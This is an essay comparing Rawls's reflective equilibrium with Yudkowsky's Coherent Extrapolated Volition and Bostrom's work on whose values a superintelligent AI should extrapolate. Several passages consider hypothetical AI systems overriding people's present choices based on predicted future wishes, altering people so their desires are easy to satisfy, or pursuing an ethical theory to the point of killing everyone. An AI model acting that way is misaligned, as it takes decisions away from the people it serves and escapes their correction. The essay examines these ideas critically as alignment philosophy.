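# Rawls's reflective equilibrium as a model for extrapolating human values in AI

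## How Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium works

Reflective equilibrium is a method for working out what to believe about moral questions. A person adjusts both her judgments about particular cases and her general principles until they agree. The American philosopher John Rawls named the method in 1971, and the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Writers on AI cite it because it resembles the idea that a powerful AI should act on what people would want after long and careful reflection instead of what they want today. The best-known version of that idea is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004.

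### Judgments, principles and revisions

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) starts from considered judgments. These are moral judgments that a person makes with confidence, adequate information and a calm mind, and without a personal stake in the answer, since judgments made under other conditions are more likely to be mistaken. Any moral conclusion can qualify if she reaches it under these conditions. Rawls's examples are the convictions that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He thinks people are much less sure how wealth and authority should be distributed, and could use a principle to guide them there.

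Next she looks for principles that would account for her judgments. Rawls compares this task to writing a grammar. Native speakers can tell a well-formed sentence from a bad one even if they can't state the rules, and a linguist tries to write rules that match their judgments. Likewise, moral principles combined with the facts of a case should yield the judgments she already makes, and they should cover cases on which she has no settled view.

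Eventually a principle and a judgment will conflict, and she has to change one of them. No rule determines which. Rawls thinks she is especially likely to give up the judgment if she can explain how she came to make it in a way that undermines her confidence in it, and if she can accept the principle's verdict instead. Norman Daniels, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives a medical example. Many people begin by thinking that rationing health care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages but people do not change race, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently need not leave one person worse off than another over a whole lifetime. Some are surprised to find that they now accept age rationing under certain conditions.

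She repeats this until her principles and judgments agree, though a new case can upset the agreement. Rawls points out that a moral reasoner may revise the judgments she is using to test her principles, whereas an astronomer who dislikes the laws of planetary motion cannot change the planets' motions to fit a more appealing theory. Most objections to the method start from this freedom to revise judgments.

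Carl Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), argues that Rawls should not have excluded hesitant judgments at the first step. Suppose two rival principles give opposite verdicts on ten cases. Someone hesitantly accepts all ten verdicts of one principle, and is completely certain of a single verdict of the other. If she excludes her hesitant judgments, the second principle wins because of one case in ten. Knight thinks she should at least be able to weigh the ten against the one. He seems right, because she can still drop a weak judgment later, but she can't learn anything from it if she excludes it at the start.

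### Goodman's logic and Rawls's first attempt

Nelson Goodman had used the idea of mutual adjustment before Rawls named it reflective equilibrium. Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which Rawls cites in a footnote, uses it to explain what justifies the rules of logic. On Goodman's account, rules of inference and the particular inferences people accept are justified by their fit with each other. Suppose a gambler bets on black because red has come up six times in a row. She accepts that inference, but everywhere else she accepts the rule that independent events do not influence each other. Because the rule accounts for many inferences that she will not give up, she has to reject the one behind her bet.

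Rawls published a forerunner of the method in 1951, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. In it, he defined competent moral judges as people of normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, reason with an open mind, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He then set seven conditions on their judgments. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the decision and must not stand to gain by it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and the judge must have looked into the facts and heard all sides. The judge must feel certain of the verdict, and other competent judges must decide similar cases the same way. Finally, the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because judgments derived from a principle cannot give it independent support.

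The next step, which Rawls called explication, was to find principles that would reproduce those judgments case by case. In this early version, a single considered judgment that contradicts the principles counts against them. By 1971, Rawls allowed the judgment to be revised instead. He had also dropped the panel of judges who had to agree. For the purposes of *A Theory of Justice*, he writes, only the views of the reader and the author count, and the two use other people's opinions to clear their own heads.

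### A worked example

Suppose a government has to choose between two policies that affect ten people. Policy X gives nine of them 12 units of income each and the tenth person 1 unit, a total of 109. Policy Y gives all ten people 10 units each, a total of 100. The reasoner begins with the principle "maximise the total", which favours X. But she judges, calmly and confidently, that Y is fairer. She has nothing to gain either way and can find no factual mistake behind her judgment, so she gives up the principle. She replaces it with "favour the worst off", which means choosing the policy that gives the poorest person the most income. This principle favours Y, where the poorest person gets 10 units instead of 1.

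Then she considers two more policies. Under P, the worst-off person gets 2 units and the other nine get 50 each. Under Q, the worst-off person gets 3 and the other nine get 4 each. Her new principle favours Q, which gives the worst-off person one more unit than P but gives each of the others 46 fewer. She cannot believe that Q is better, so she must revise again.

An obvious fix is to add up everyone's income but count the worst-off person's income *w* times. The policies then score as follows.

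| Policy | Worst off | Other nine, each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 12 | 108 + *w* |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 90 + 10*w* |
| P | 2 | 50 | 450 + 2*w* |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 36 + 3*w* |

Y beats X whenever *w* is greater than 2, and P beats Q whenever *w* is less than 414, so any weight between 2 and 414 fits both of her judgments. One careful person might settle on a weight of 3 and another on a weight of 100, and neither would have a conflict left to resolve. But they would disagree about a new case in which policy R gives the worst-off person 5 units and the others 20 each, while policy S gives the worst-off person 6 and the others 15 each. R scores higher with a weight of 3 (195 to 153), and S scores higher with a weight of 100 (735 to 680). Unless one of them finds her own verdict on R and S hard to accept, both can keep their weights.

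Someone else might consider P and Q and decline to revise. Rawls left open whether even one person has a unique equilibrium to reach. He defends a relative of "favour the worst off" that he calls the difference principle: economic inequalities are just only if they make the worst off as well off as possible. He considers an objection similar to P and Q, that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better placed another billion dollars to depend on whether the least favoured gain or lose a penny. Part of his answer is that such choices do not come up. He argues that in a society with equal liberties and open careers, larger rewards for the better off pay for training and encourage better work, which also raises the position of the worst off, up to a point. A reader who accepts this economics can keep the principle and set P and Q aside as a choice that no real society will face.

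### Narrow and wide equilibrium

So far the reasoner has tested her judgments only against the few principles that occurred to her. If she stops there, having made only minor changes to her initial judgments, she has reached a narrow reflective equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she must also weigh many rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about things like human psychology and how societies work. She must be willing to revise any of her judgments along the way. Rawls drew this distinction in 1971, though without the labels, and said that moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind. A narrow equilibrium describes a person's moral outlook more or less as it stands. A utilitarian and a libertarian could each have one, and as Daniels observes, this doesn't settle which of them to believe.

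In a 1979 article discussed in Cunningham's *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium* (2014), Daniels formulates reflective equilibrium as requiring coherence among three sets of beliefs held by one person: her considered judgments, her moral principles and the relevant background theories. The income example shows how much background theories can matter. Rawls notes that utilitarians standardly assume that an extra unit of income benefits a person less the more she already has. One simple way to express this is to suppose that well-being rises with the natural logarithm of income. Total well-being is then 22.4 under X and 23.0 under Y, and 35.9 under P and 13.6 under Q. "Maximise the total" therefore agrees with both of her judgments if the total is of well-being rather than income, so she abandoned the principle too early.

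However, she should not adopt the logarithm just because it gives her the answers she wanted. Daniels adds what he calls an independence constraint, which requires the background theories to have some support beyond the judgments that the principles already match. Here that would mean evidence about how money affects people at different incomes. Without such evidence, the theory adds nothing to the narrow fit.

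Rawls says that an ideal wide equilibrium would involve considering every conception of justice to which a person might plausibly conform her judgments, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments. He doubts that anyone can reach this ideal, so in practice he compares his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

Michael DePaul, whose work Knight takes up, distinguishes two readings of how a person may revise her judgments. On the conservative reading, she changes them only to remove incoherence, and always in favour of the beliefs she held most strongly at the start. DePaul remarks that anyone with the relevant rational capacities, or "perhaps a machine", could then do the work for her. He and Knight prefer the radical reading, on which her starting judgments do not determine her final ones. She may change her mind in whatever way reflection leads her to, and experiences can play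 a role as well as arguments. Knight gives the example of a white middle-class man who corrects for some of what his upbringing left out by watching a film about the lives of black working-class women.

### The original position is something else

People often confuse reflective equilibrium with Rawls's original position, an imaginary situation in which people choose principles of justice for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know whether they are rich or poor, talented or not, or what they want from life, so they cannot rig the principles in their own favour. Rawls argues that the principles they would choose are the just ones.

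We use the original position to generate principles, and reflective equilibrium to judge whether to trust the original position. In the income example, if a person behind the veil assumes an equal chance of being any of the ten people, and cares only about her expected income, she will choose X, because its average is 10.9 and Y's is 10. Rawls recognises that this reasoning leads to a principle of maximising the average, and he sets out to show that a properly described original position excludes it. He says that if the choice behind the veil clashes with considered judgments, we can revise the judgments or redescribe the situation. The utilitarian R. M. Hare complained that this amounts to rigging the contract until it yields the answers Rawls already wanted. Hare would be right if the match with those answers were the only argument for the description, but Rawls holds that each condition,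 such as the ban on tailoring principles to one's own case, also needs to be reasonable by itself.

Reflective equilibrium does not require the veil of ignorance either. A utilitarian who rejects the veil can still seek reflective equilibrium.

### What an equilibrium justifies

Rawls writes that the justification of his principles is "a matter of the mutual support of many considerations". He does not claim that they are necessary truths or that they follow from any. On the usual understanding, a person who reaches a wide equilibrium has good reason to hold the beliefs in it, though those beliefs may still be false. Knight points out that even moral realists, who think that moral truths exist independently of what anyone believes, can therefore treat the method as a way of justifying beliefs.

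Richard Brandt, another utilitarian, argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making beliefs more coherent does not make them better justified unless some of them were credible to begin with. He thought that holding a moral conviction firmly does not make it credible, and asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" Observations give scientific beliefs some initial credibility because we have an account of how the world causes those observations. Daniels concedes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that nobody has a comparable account for moral judgments.

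The main reply is that Brandt looks for justification in the wrong place. T. M. Scanlon, in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), stresses the process, in which people identify their considered judgments, learn more about them and perhaps modify them while looking for principles. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses this to argue that Brandt's objection is really to narrow equilibrium, where reflection changes little. Knight adds that wide reflection obliges a person to ask where her judgments came from and why other people disagree, so if she condemns some sexual practice only because of a religion she no longer believes in, she is likely to notice. Knight also argues that a belief's surviving this process is weak evidence that it is true, because on several views about the nature of morality careful reflection would bring people closer to the truth. Weak evidence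 can settle a question when there is no other kind, and Brandt has no observations of right and wrong to offer instead.

This reply is partly right, because someone who has checked her facts, heard the best opposing arguments and given up the judgments she could not defend is in a better position than someone who has done none of this. Brandt's alternative is not obviously safer, either. He wanted to derive moral principles from desires that had survived repeated exposure to facts and logic, but Daniels answers that the upbringing and society that shape people's moral judgments also shape their desires.

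But the reply does not give Brandt what he asked for. The reasoner drops a judgment when it conflicts with something else she believes. The correction has outside support if that belief is a fact about the world, but if it is another moral judgment, the correction is only as good as that judgment. If all her moral judgments are biased in the same direction, revising them against each other will not reveal the bias. Knight's claim that reflection provides evidence of truth assumes that removing distortions does not tend to lead people away from the truth. This assumption is reasonable, but reflection cannot establish it. Knight also admits that the deepest prejudices may survive reflection.

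Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath press the point with the extreme case of a person who believes that killing at random is morally required. If he is calm, confident and disinterested, his belief counts as a considered judgment, and he will give it up only if it conflicts with others he holds more firmly. Defenders of the method compare him to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and still reaches unreasonable conclusions. The comparison helps them less than they think, because scientific procedure requires a theory to fit outside evidence such as fossils, while reflective equilibrium only requires the man's principles to fit his other beliefs.

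## Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition compared with Rawls's method

A person who seeks reflective equilibrium can correct her moral mistakes as she finds them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) worried that an AI could make such correction impossible. Suppose programmers write a short list of moral principles into an AI more powerful than all of humanity. If one of the principles is wrong, or the list leaves something out, the AI will go on enforcing the mistake after everyone has noticed it.

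Yudkowsky was sure that any such list would leave things out. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI that captured ten of them perfectly would still disregard the others. It might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. He also thought that later generations might find some of today's ordinary practices as appalling as we now find slavery. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong. So he proposed that the AI should first work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected better, and then act on that. He considered it a separate and harder problem to make an AI reliably pursue any goal at all, and he left that problem out of the paper.

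### Fred and the boxes

Fred wants a diamond. It is in box B, but he thinks it is in box A, so he asks for box A. Someone who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses "extrapolation" to mean working out a person's volition by predicting what they would want if their knowledge, thinking and character were improved in specified ways.

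This case is easy because Fred has only one false belief. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He would have to face moral questions he can't yet formulate, and he might not recognise the person he had become by the end. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

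### The definition, phrase by phrase

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone at once. Yudkowsky defines it, "in poetic terms", as what we would wish for if we met certain conditions.

"Knew more" covers cases like the diamond, while "thought faster" covers cases in which a person has the facts but has not found the best plan. Someone who intends to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends "thought faster" to include thinking better, as a person might with more neurons.

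The clause "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that a person would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve and made up the justification. It would also find that Fred sincerely believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he had less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

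Yudkowsky includes the phrase "had grown up farther together" because people form their values around other people. The AI should predict how people would develop while living and arguing with one another, not how each would develop alone. It can ignore social influences that people would not want it to count, such as trashy television.

The phrase "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" concerns how predictable the extrapolation is. Humanity's future may depend on decisions that nobody has made yet, and where the AI cannot predict those decisions, it should leave the options open. "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" concerns agreement between people. An AI might be certain that half of humanity would want one thing and half the opposite, so the extrapolation converges but the wishes do not cohere. Or it might be certain that everyone would eventually agree but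 unable to tell on what. Coherence is also not decided by majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a minor, confused one held by 60%.

The final phrases give people some control over the procedure itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means the AI should count only the desires people would want it to count. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

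### When the AI should act on a prediction

Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolated wish a poor basis for action. Spread is how unpredictable or variable the result is. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things the AI can't compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. Fred would agree to box B as soon as he heard where the diamond was, so the distance is short. At medium distance, he would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious, and at long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

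All three count more heavily against an instruction to "do this" than against a "don't". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the results are too unpredictable or contradictory overall, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

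Yudkowsky had second thoughts about his rules on coherence and influence within two days of writing them. He intended CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what humanity would like to put in its place, which might be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, or something that is not an AI at all. But an AI that needs very wide agreement before it can act will also struggle to replace a flawed starting procedure. He therefore treated the rules as possible features of a later system, and would use them at the start only if they did not get in the way of replacing the initial dynamic.

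Yudkowsky imagines the AI extrapolating from a detailed model of each person's mind. It would estimate what the person would think after receiving new knowledge, thinking for a year, or growing up for another fifty. These estimates could be approximate. For instance, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would accept some proposition, without being able to identify which people. Yudkowsky allows that there may be no definite answer to what people would conclude, even in principle, so the AI would predict a range of possibilities. He wants the question framed so that approximating the answer is a matter of simple fact, but he does not explain how an AI could do it.

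### Who connected CEV with Rawls

Yudkowsky mentions neither Rawls nor reflective equilibrium in the 2004 paper. He says he began thinking about volition this way when he read *Diaspora*, a science fiction novel by Greg Egan.

Two of Yudkowsky's remarks resemble Rawls's method. He requires the procedure to be "consistent under reflection", and he says that definitions of wisdom can "iterate into a steady state". The AI can ask how a person would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to a version of that person who is wiser by that definition, and continue until the answer stops changing. This avoids the circularity of starting with what the person would count as wise if they were wiser.

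Another passage is closer to the original position. In it, a man called Dennis thinks it would be fair for him to own the world, and Yudkowsky asks in reply what policy people would recommend to an AI's programmers if he deleted their names from the advice before reading it. Like the veil of ignorance, deleting the names stops people from tailoring the rules to their advantage, though the resemblance doesn't show that he got the idea from Rawls.

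Yudkowsky was using Rawls's term by December 2008, when he wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the task was to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and let the AI replace itself with whatever code had the most coherent support among them. A commenter objected that "reflective equilibrium" here seemed to mean only that a mind "can't think of any more changes that it wants to make", which leaves open what should count as a change it wants. The objection is fair, because Rawls's term describes a fit between judgments and principles, while Yudkowsky used it for the point where a mind stops revising itself. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a later post about AI control, similarly lists reflective equilibrium among processes whose stopping condition is defined in terms of the process itself.

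Other writers also made the comparison. Tarleton (2010), in a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes the aim as discovering what goals we would "upon reflection" want AI systems to have. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) go further in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagining a person who adjusts her particular preferences and her general policies about preferences to fit each other until she reaches reflective equilibrium, a term for which they cite Daniels. They identify this as a description of "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value, and classify CEV as one of these theories. Bostrom (2014) mentions reflective equilibrium in an endnote, and Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, makes the analogy in one sentence, citing *A Theory of Justice*.

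Yudkowsky's clearest acknowledgement of Rawls is in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an undated page on a website that he helped to write. It lists the closest antecedents in academic philosophy as Rawls's and Goodman's reflective equilibrium, the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, and Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, which holds that moral words refer to whatever best fits the moral outlook people would reach after enough reflection and debate. These are antecedents of a theory about what "right" means, and Arbital covers the AI proposal on a separate page. Calling them antecedents also does not amount to saying that Yudkowsky learned from them.

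Rawls directly influenced other work in machine ethics. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, a research team says his 1951 paper inspired its solution to the problem of finding a principle to settle conflicts between duties.

### Reaching an equilibrium and having it predicted

In Rawls's method, the person does the reflecting, alone or, as Daniels notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with others. In CEV, an AI predicts the result, and the person may never do the reflecting.

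In the income example, there is a point when the reasoner has adopted "favour the worst off" but has not yet thought about policies P and Q. An AI predicts that once she does, she will decide to count the worst-off person's income three times. It has to choose now between policy S, which is slightly better for the worst-off person, and policy R, which is better for everyone else. She would choose S under her present principle, but the AI chooses R for her because she would choose it under the principle it predicts she will adopt.

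At this point she has no reason of her own to accept R. If the AI shows her P and Q, she can think it through herself, and the prediction has merely helped her find a useful example. If the AI only reports the result, she has evidence about what she would conclude but doesn't know why. Yudkowsky would rather the AI did not explain, because he thinks that people should work out their own philosophies and that a CEV which argued with them, or even displayed its reasoning, would harm them.

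The AI must also predict which weight the reasoner will reach, while she can keep whichever one she reaches. Many weights fit her judgments about the first four policies, and the one she settles on might depend on which further cases she happens to consider. R is better than S only if the weight is below 45, so if the AI thinks she is equally likely to end up at 3 or at 100, it cannot use her predicted equilibrium to choose between them. It can still be confident that she will prefer Y to X and P to Q, so it can act on those verdicts and leave the choice between R and S open.

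How much an AI could predict about the results of a person's reflection depends partly on what reflection is like. DePaul's remark about a machine doing a person's reflecting applied only to the conservative reading, on which the person just removes inconsistencies. Yudkowsky's account of his own moral thinking is closer to the radical reading, since he works at the question gradually and waits for a good idea. He wants CEV to extrapolate that process, which is probably much harder to predict than the removal of inconsistencies. He also recognizes that people must have some way of answering moral questions besides consulting their extrapolated volitions, or the AI would have nothing to extrapolate.

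The two procedures also differ in what they allow to change. Rawls has people revise their beliefs and principles, starting with judgments made under good but ordinary conditions. Knight quotes Rawls's description of these as the judgments in which our moral capacities are most likely to appear "without distortion". CEV changes the capacities themselves by making people more intelligent and closer to the people they wish they were.

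CEV partly answers the worry that reflection leaves hidden biases in place. An AI that could read Fred's mind would discover that he had rationalised his hatred of Steve, which Fred might never notice by comparing his own moral beliefs. But the discovery changes his volition only because he already disapproves of killing from hatred. If he had been proud of his hatred and wished for more of it, CEV might have strengthened it. Kelly and McGrath's calm believer in random killing could therefore be as much of a problem for CEV as he is for Rawls.

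The methods also differ in that reflective equilibrium gives a person principles and judgments she is justified in holding, while CEV produces decisions that need not follow from any principle. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that a single unifying moral theory exists. In an email written soon after the paper, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing* (2004), he says that the AI should work out what extrapolated humankind would decide, not merely what it would want. An AI whose goal was to satisfy human desires could succeed by altering people so that their desires were easy to satisfy. He wants the AI instead to treat its own decision-making as an approximation of humanity's.

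In Rawls's method, a person who understands the proposed principles and still finds them unacceptable is not in reflective equilibrium, so she can reject them. Yudkowsky gives people a similar veto over human helpers. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because humans extrapolate badly and like to meddle. He does not give people this veto over the AI, which gives their present wishes some weight but may override them if their future selves would be horrified by the result. He says that a CEV has "no moral authority", so people may go on disagreeing with it while it acts. He expects direct voting to take over once people are wise enough, and he considers having someone check the predicted outcome before launch, but neither gives each person a veto now.

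Yudkowsky's argument for overriding people is strongest when the stakes are life and death. He imagines Fred ordering a genie to stop warning him and grant a dangerous wish, and sees little moral difference between a genie that obeys and a murderer. That seems right if the wish would kill Fred. But the reasoner choosing between R and S has made no factual mistake and faces no disaster; she has not finished thinking. Acting on her predicted conclusion takes a moral decision away from her without protecting her from anything. Yudkowsky's higher bar for "do this" would prevent some of these cases, but he was no longer sure that it belonged in the initial dynamic.

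### Whether ideal advisor theories are the closer precedent

Ideal advisor theories define the good or the right as what a fully informed, rational judge or an improved version of oneself would approve or want. In Railton's version, roughly, what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and rational. For example, in the case of Fred's diamond, a better-informed Fred would want the actual Fred to choose box B, even if the actual Fred never learns why.

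There is a good case that CEV belongs with these theories. They determine what a person would want if she were improved, then apply the answer to people who have not improved. Nobody has to go through the reflection. CEV shares all of these features, which are the main ways it differs from Rawls's method.

The case for comparing Yudkowsky's method to Rawls's rests on how it improves people's values. An ideal advisor theorist usually decides in advance what counts as an improvement, such as full information or freedom from errors of reasoning. Yudkowsky also starts with a list, but he lets people's own values determine which desires count and what it means to be wiser, and these answers can change as the process continues. This is much like Rawls's mutual adjustment of judgments and principles. The story of Fred and Steve fits Rawls particularly well. Fred's plan conflicts with a principle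 he accepts, and he would give it up after learning how he came to form it. Rawls thinks people are most likely to drop a judgment in such cases. Arbital also lists considering more arguments as one of the main directions of extrapolation, alongside greater knowledge and self-understanding, and weighing rival arguments is central to wide reflective equilibrium.

Muehlhauser and Helm obscure a dispute when they group reflective equilibrium with ideal preference theories. Their examples of ideal preference theories include Brandt's 1979 book, in which he attacked reflective equilibrium for relying on moral convictions. CEV matches Rawls's method in this respect, since Yudkowsky includes people's moral beliefs and arguments in what the AI extrapolates.

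Ideal advisor theories are a closer precedent for CEV as a whole than reflective equilibrium is, because CEV tells an AI to act on the wishes of idealized versions of people, who do not yet exist and may never exist. Reflective equilibrium better describes some of the thinking the AI would have to predict. Muehlhauser and Helm combine the two in this way when they say an AI could use what a person would want after reaching reflective equilibrium.

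Neither precedent explains why different people's wishes should have to agree. The closest requirement in Rawls is agreement among competent judges, which he imposed in 1951 and had dropped by 1971. Without that requirement, two careful people can disagree about R and S and each keep their own principles, but an AI that acts for both of them has to choose one policy.

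## Whose reflection counts, in Bostrom's account and in current AI systems

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks what goal to give an AI far more intelligent than any human. This involves deciding whose values the AI should act on, which Rawls never had to do.

Bostrom takes little from Rawls in answering the question of whose reflection counts. In the main text of chapter 13, he names ideal observer theories as forerunners of CEV. He mentions reflective equilibrium in one sentence of an endnote, which cites Rawls and Goodman. An endnote to an earlier chapter explains the veil of ignorance, but Bostrom does not bring it into the main text of chapter 13.

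### From one reasoner to many

Bostrom thinks programmers who chose the AI's goal directly would probably choose badly. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even a programmer who found the right theory could get the details wrong. Suppose the right theory is hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. The programmer would still have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one.

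Bostrom's alternative is indirect normativity, which means giving the AI a procedure for finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. His main example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He supports the approach with a "principle of epistemic deference", which says that because a superintelligence would probably have truer beliefs than we do on most topics, we should "defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible".

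This is a good reason to let such an AI predict what Fred would think after fifty more years of growing up, but it doesn't help us decide whether Fred's views should count. Even an AI that knew exactly what every human and every chimpanzee would want after ideal reflection would need instructions about which of them to act for. Telling it to do whatever "we" would want doesn't settle this, because we would first have to specify who "we" are.

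Rawls's reasoner can ignore this problem because she is examining her own beliefs. She may conclude that animals matter a great deal without any animal taking part in her reflection. Her equilibrium also doesn't bind anyone else. CEV's output could govern everyone, so people left out of the reflection may lose something by being excluded.

Bostrom considers avoiding the problem by telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and letting it work out what that is. Nobody would then have to choose whose wishes to extrapolate. But if hedonism turned out to be true, the AI might convert all the matter it could reach into machinery for producing pleasure, and kill everyone in the process. Bostrom says he would be inclined to keep one galaxy for humans and animals and give up the rest. An AI instructed only to do what is right would have no reason to honour that preference. Anyone who shares it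 has to give some weight to people's wishes, and so has to decide whose wishes count.

### The extrapolation base

Bostrom uses the term "extrapolation base" for the set of individuals whose wishes the AI extrapolates. He points out that the obvious choice, "everybody", leaves open whether to include fetuses, people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, animals, digital minds (minds that run as software) and extraterrestrials. He also asks whether a patient whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated should count once or twice.

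These cases are difficult for different reasons. A dead person had values that an AI might reconstruct from records. Future people will have values, but an AI could not list those people before acting, because its actions would partly determine who comes to exist. It is unclear what "knew more and thought faster" would mean for a chicken, since a chicken that could follow a moral argument would be a very different kind of animal.

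Infants raise a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's mind contains no expectation of becoming an adult human. That expectation comes from the baby's genes and parents, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's mind might turn it into a vastly more capable infant. He raises much the same problem for people with Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what the rest of us would call rescue. He thinks most people's extrapolated wishes would probably favour letting babies grow up, which is one of his reasons for extrapolating humanity together instead of granting each individual's wishes separately. This is a sensible answer for babies, but it lets other people's reflection decide what happens to them.

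### Letting the first group decide

Bostrom suggests starting with all the adults alive when the AI is created, and letting their extrapolated wishes determine whether and how to expand that group. Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in 2004, starting with the billions of existing humans and letting them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

One good reason to start with living adults is that programmers would not need to solve the problem of animal minds before launch. Bostrom adds that people at the margins of the base are few compared with living adults, so including or excluding fetuses, for example, may make little difference to the result. Those left out of the base can still be protected. If living adults would on reflection want to protect animals, the AI would do so.

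The argument from small numbers does not extend to animals, future people or digital minds, all of which could greatly outnumber living adults. Bostrom also warns that if the AI acts only where people broadly agree, a minority could cast an "ungenerous blocking vote" and leave animals or digital minds without protection, a result he says might be "morally rotten".

Suppose the base consists of 100 people, and the AI needs 80% agreement to act. After reflection, 70 of them would admit digital minds to the base and 30 would firmly refuse, so the digital minds stay out. Now suppose the programmers had also included 100 digital minds from the beginning, all of which want to stay. Then 170 of the 200 members, or 85%, would be in favour of including digital minds, so they would stay in. The humans hold the same views in both cases, but each base keeps the members it started with.

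Lowering the threshold to 60% would let the 70 generous people admit the digital minds, but it would also make excluding people easier. Yudkowsky worries that only 20% of humanity might be kind after extrapolation, while the other 80% remain selfish. The selfish majority could rewrite the procedure to include only themselves, or pass a rule allowing anyone with a computer to do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The victims would be minds outside the base, so, as Yudkowsky observes, the rule would not harm any of the people voting on it, apart from offending the 20% who care about fairness.

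A threshold above 80% would stop the selfish majority in this case, but it would also block the 70 who want to admit the digital minds. Yudkowsky's doubts about requiring wide agreement favour the lower threshold, since he wanted humanity to be able to replace a flawed starting procedure. But the lower threshold would weaken the blocking vote, which would help a majority that wants to exclude others.

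Letting living adult humans decide who counts assumes an answer to that question. It gives them the power to admit everyone else, and they may use it badly. It could still be the best starting point, because we have a better idea of what it would mean for an adult to reflect than for a chicken. That is a reason to consult adults about animals, but it does not show that adults are entitled to outvote them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, aim for an inclusive future that takes account of all kinds of beings that AI affects. Starting with adult humans will produce such a future only if enough of them would want it.

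The veil of ignorance would not help much either, because someone must first decide who the people behind it should imagine they could become. If they know they will be human adults, they have little selfish reason to protect anyone else, but they have a strong reason to protect chickens if they might turn out to be chickens.

### Reasons to exclude people, and reasons not to

Bostrom expects some groups to try to enlarge their share of the future by keeping others out of the extrapolation base. The AI's sponsors might say they deserve the outcome because they paid for it. He replies that the project exposes everyone on Earth to an enormous risk, and that only a stake in the result would adequately compensate them. Others might say that much of humanity is too wicked to include. Bostrom grants that nobody knows how much good there is in the average person, but suspects that those keenest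 to exclude others are worse than average.

He also thinks people with opposed values could agree to include everyone. He imagines a member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would be happy with a compromise such as educating girls only up to ninth grade, but both might accept CEV. The Taliban member believes that his religion is true and that unprejudiced people who studied scripture properly would see this. The Humanist believes that people who knew more would come to share her principles.

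They cannot both be right, so their agreement depends on at least one of them being overconfident, and it might end as soon as either saw the AI's prediction. That makes CEV a good way to avoid a fight before launch, but a poor basis for saying that the losing side consented to the result. A believer who suspected that his faith would not survive wider knowledge would also have good reason to refuse the agreement.

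Yudkowsky tries to reach such people with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are technically brilliant and sincerely afraid of making a mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the AI in their place. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, but they might persuade him to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, so they should do the same. The argument has some force for anyone who accepts that he might be wrong about something fundamental. Yudkowsky admits that it will not move someone who simply wants to rule the world.

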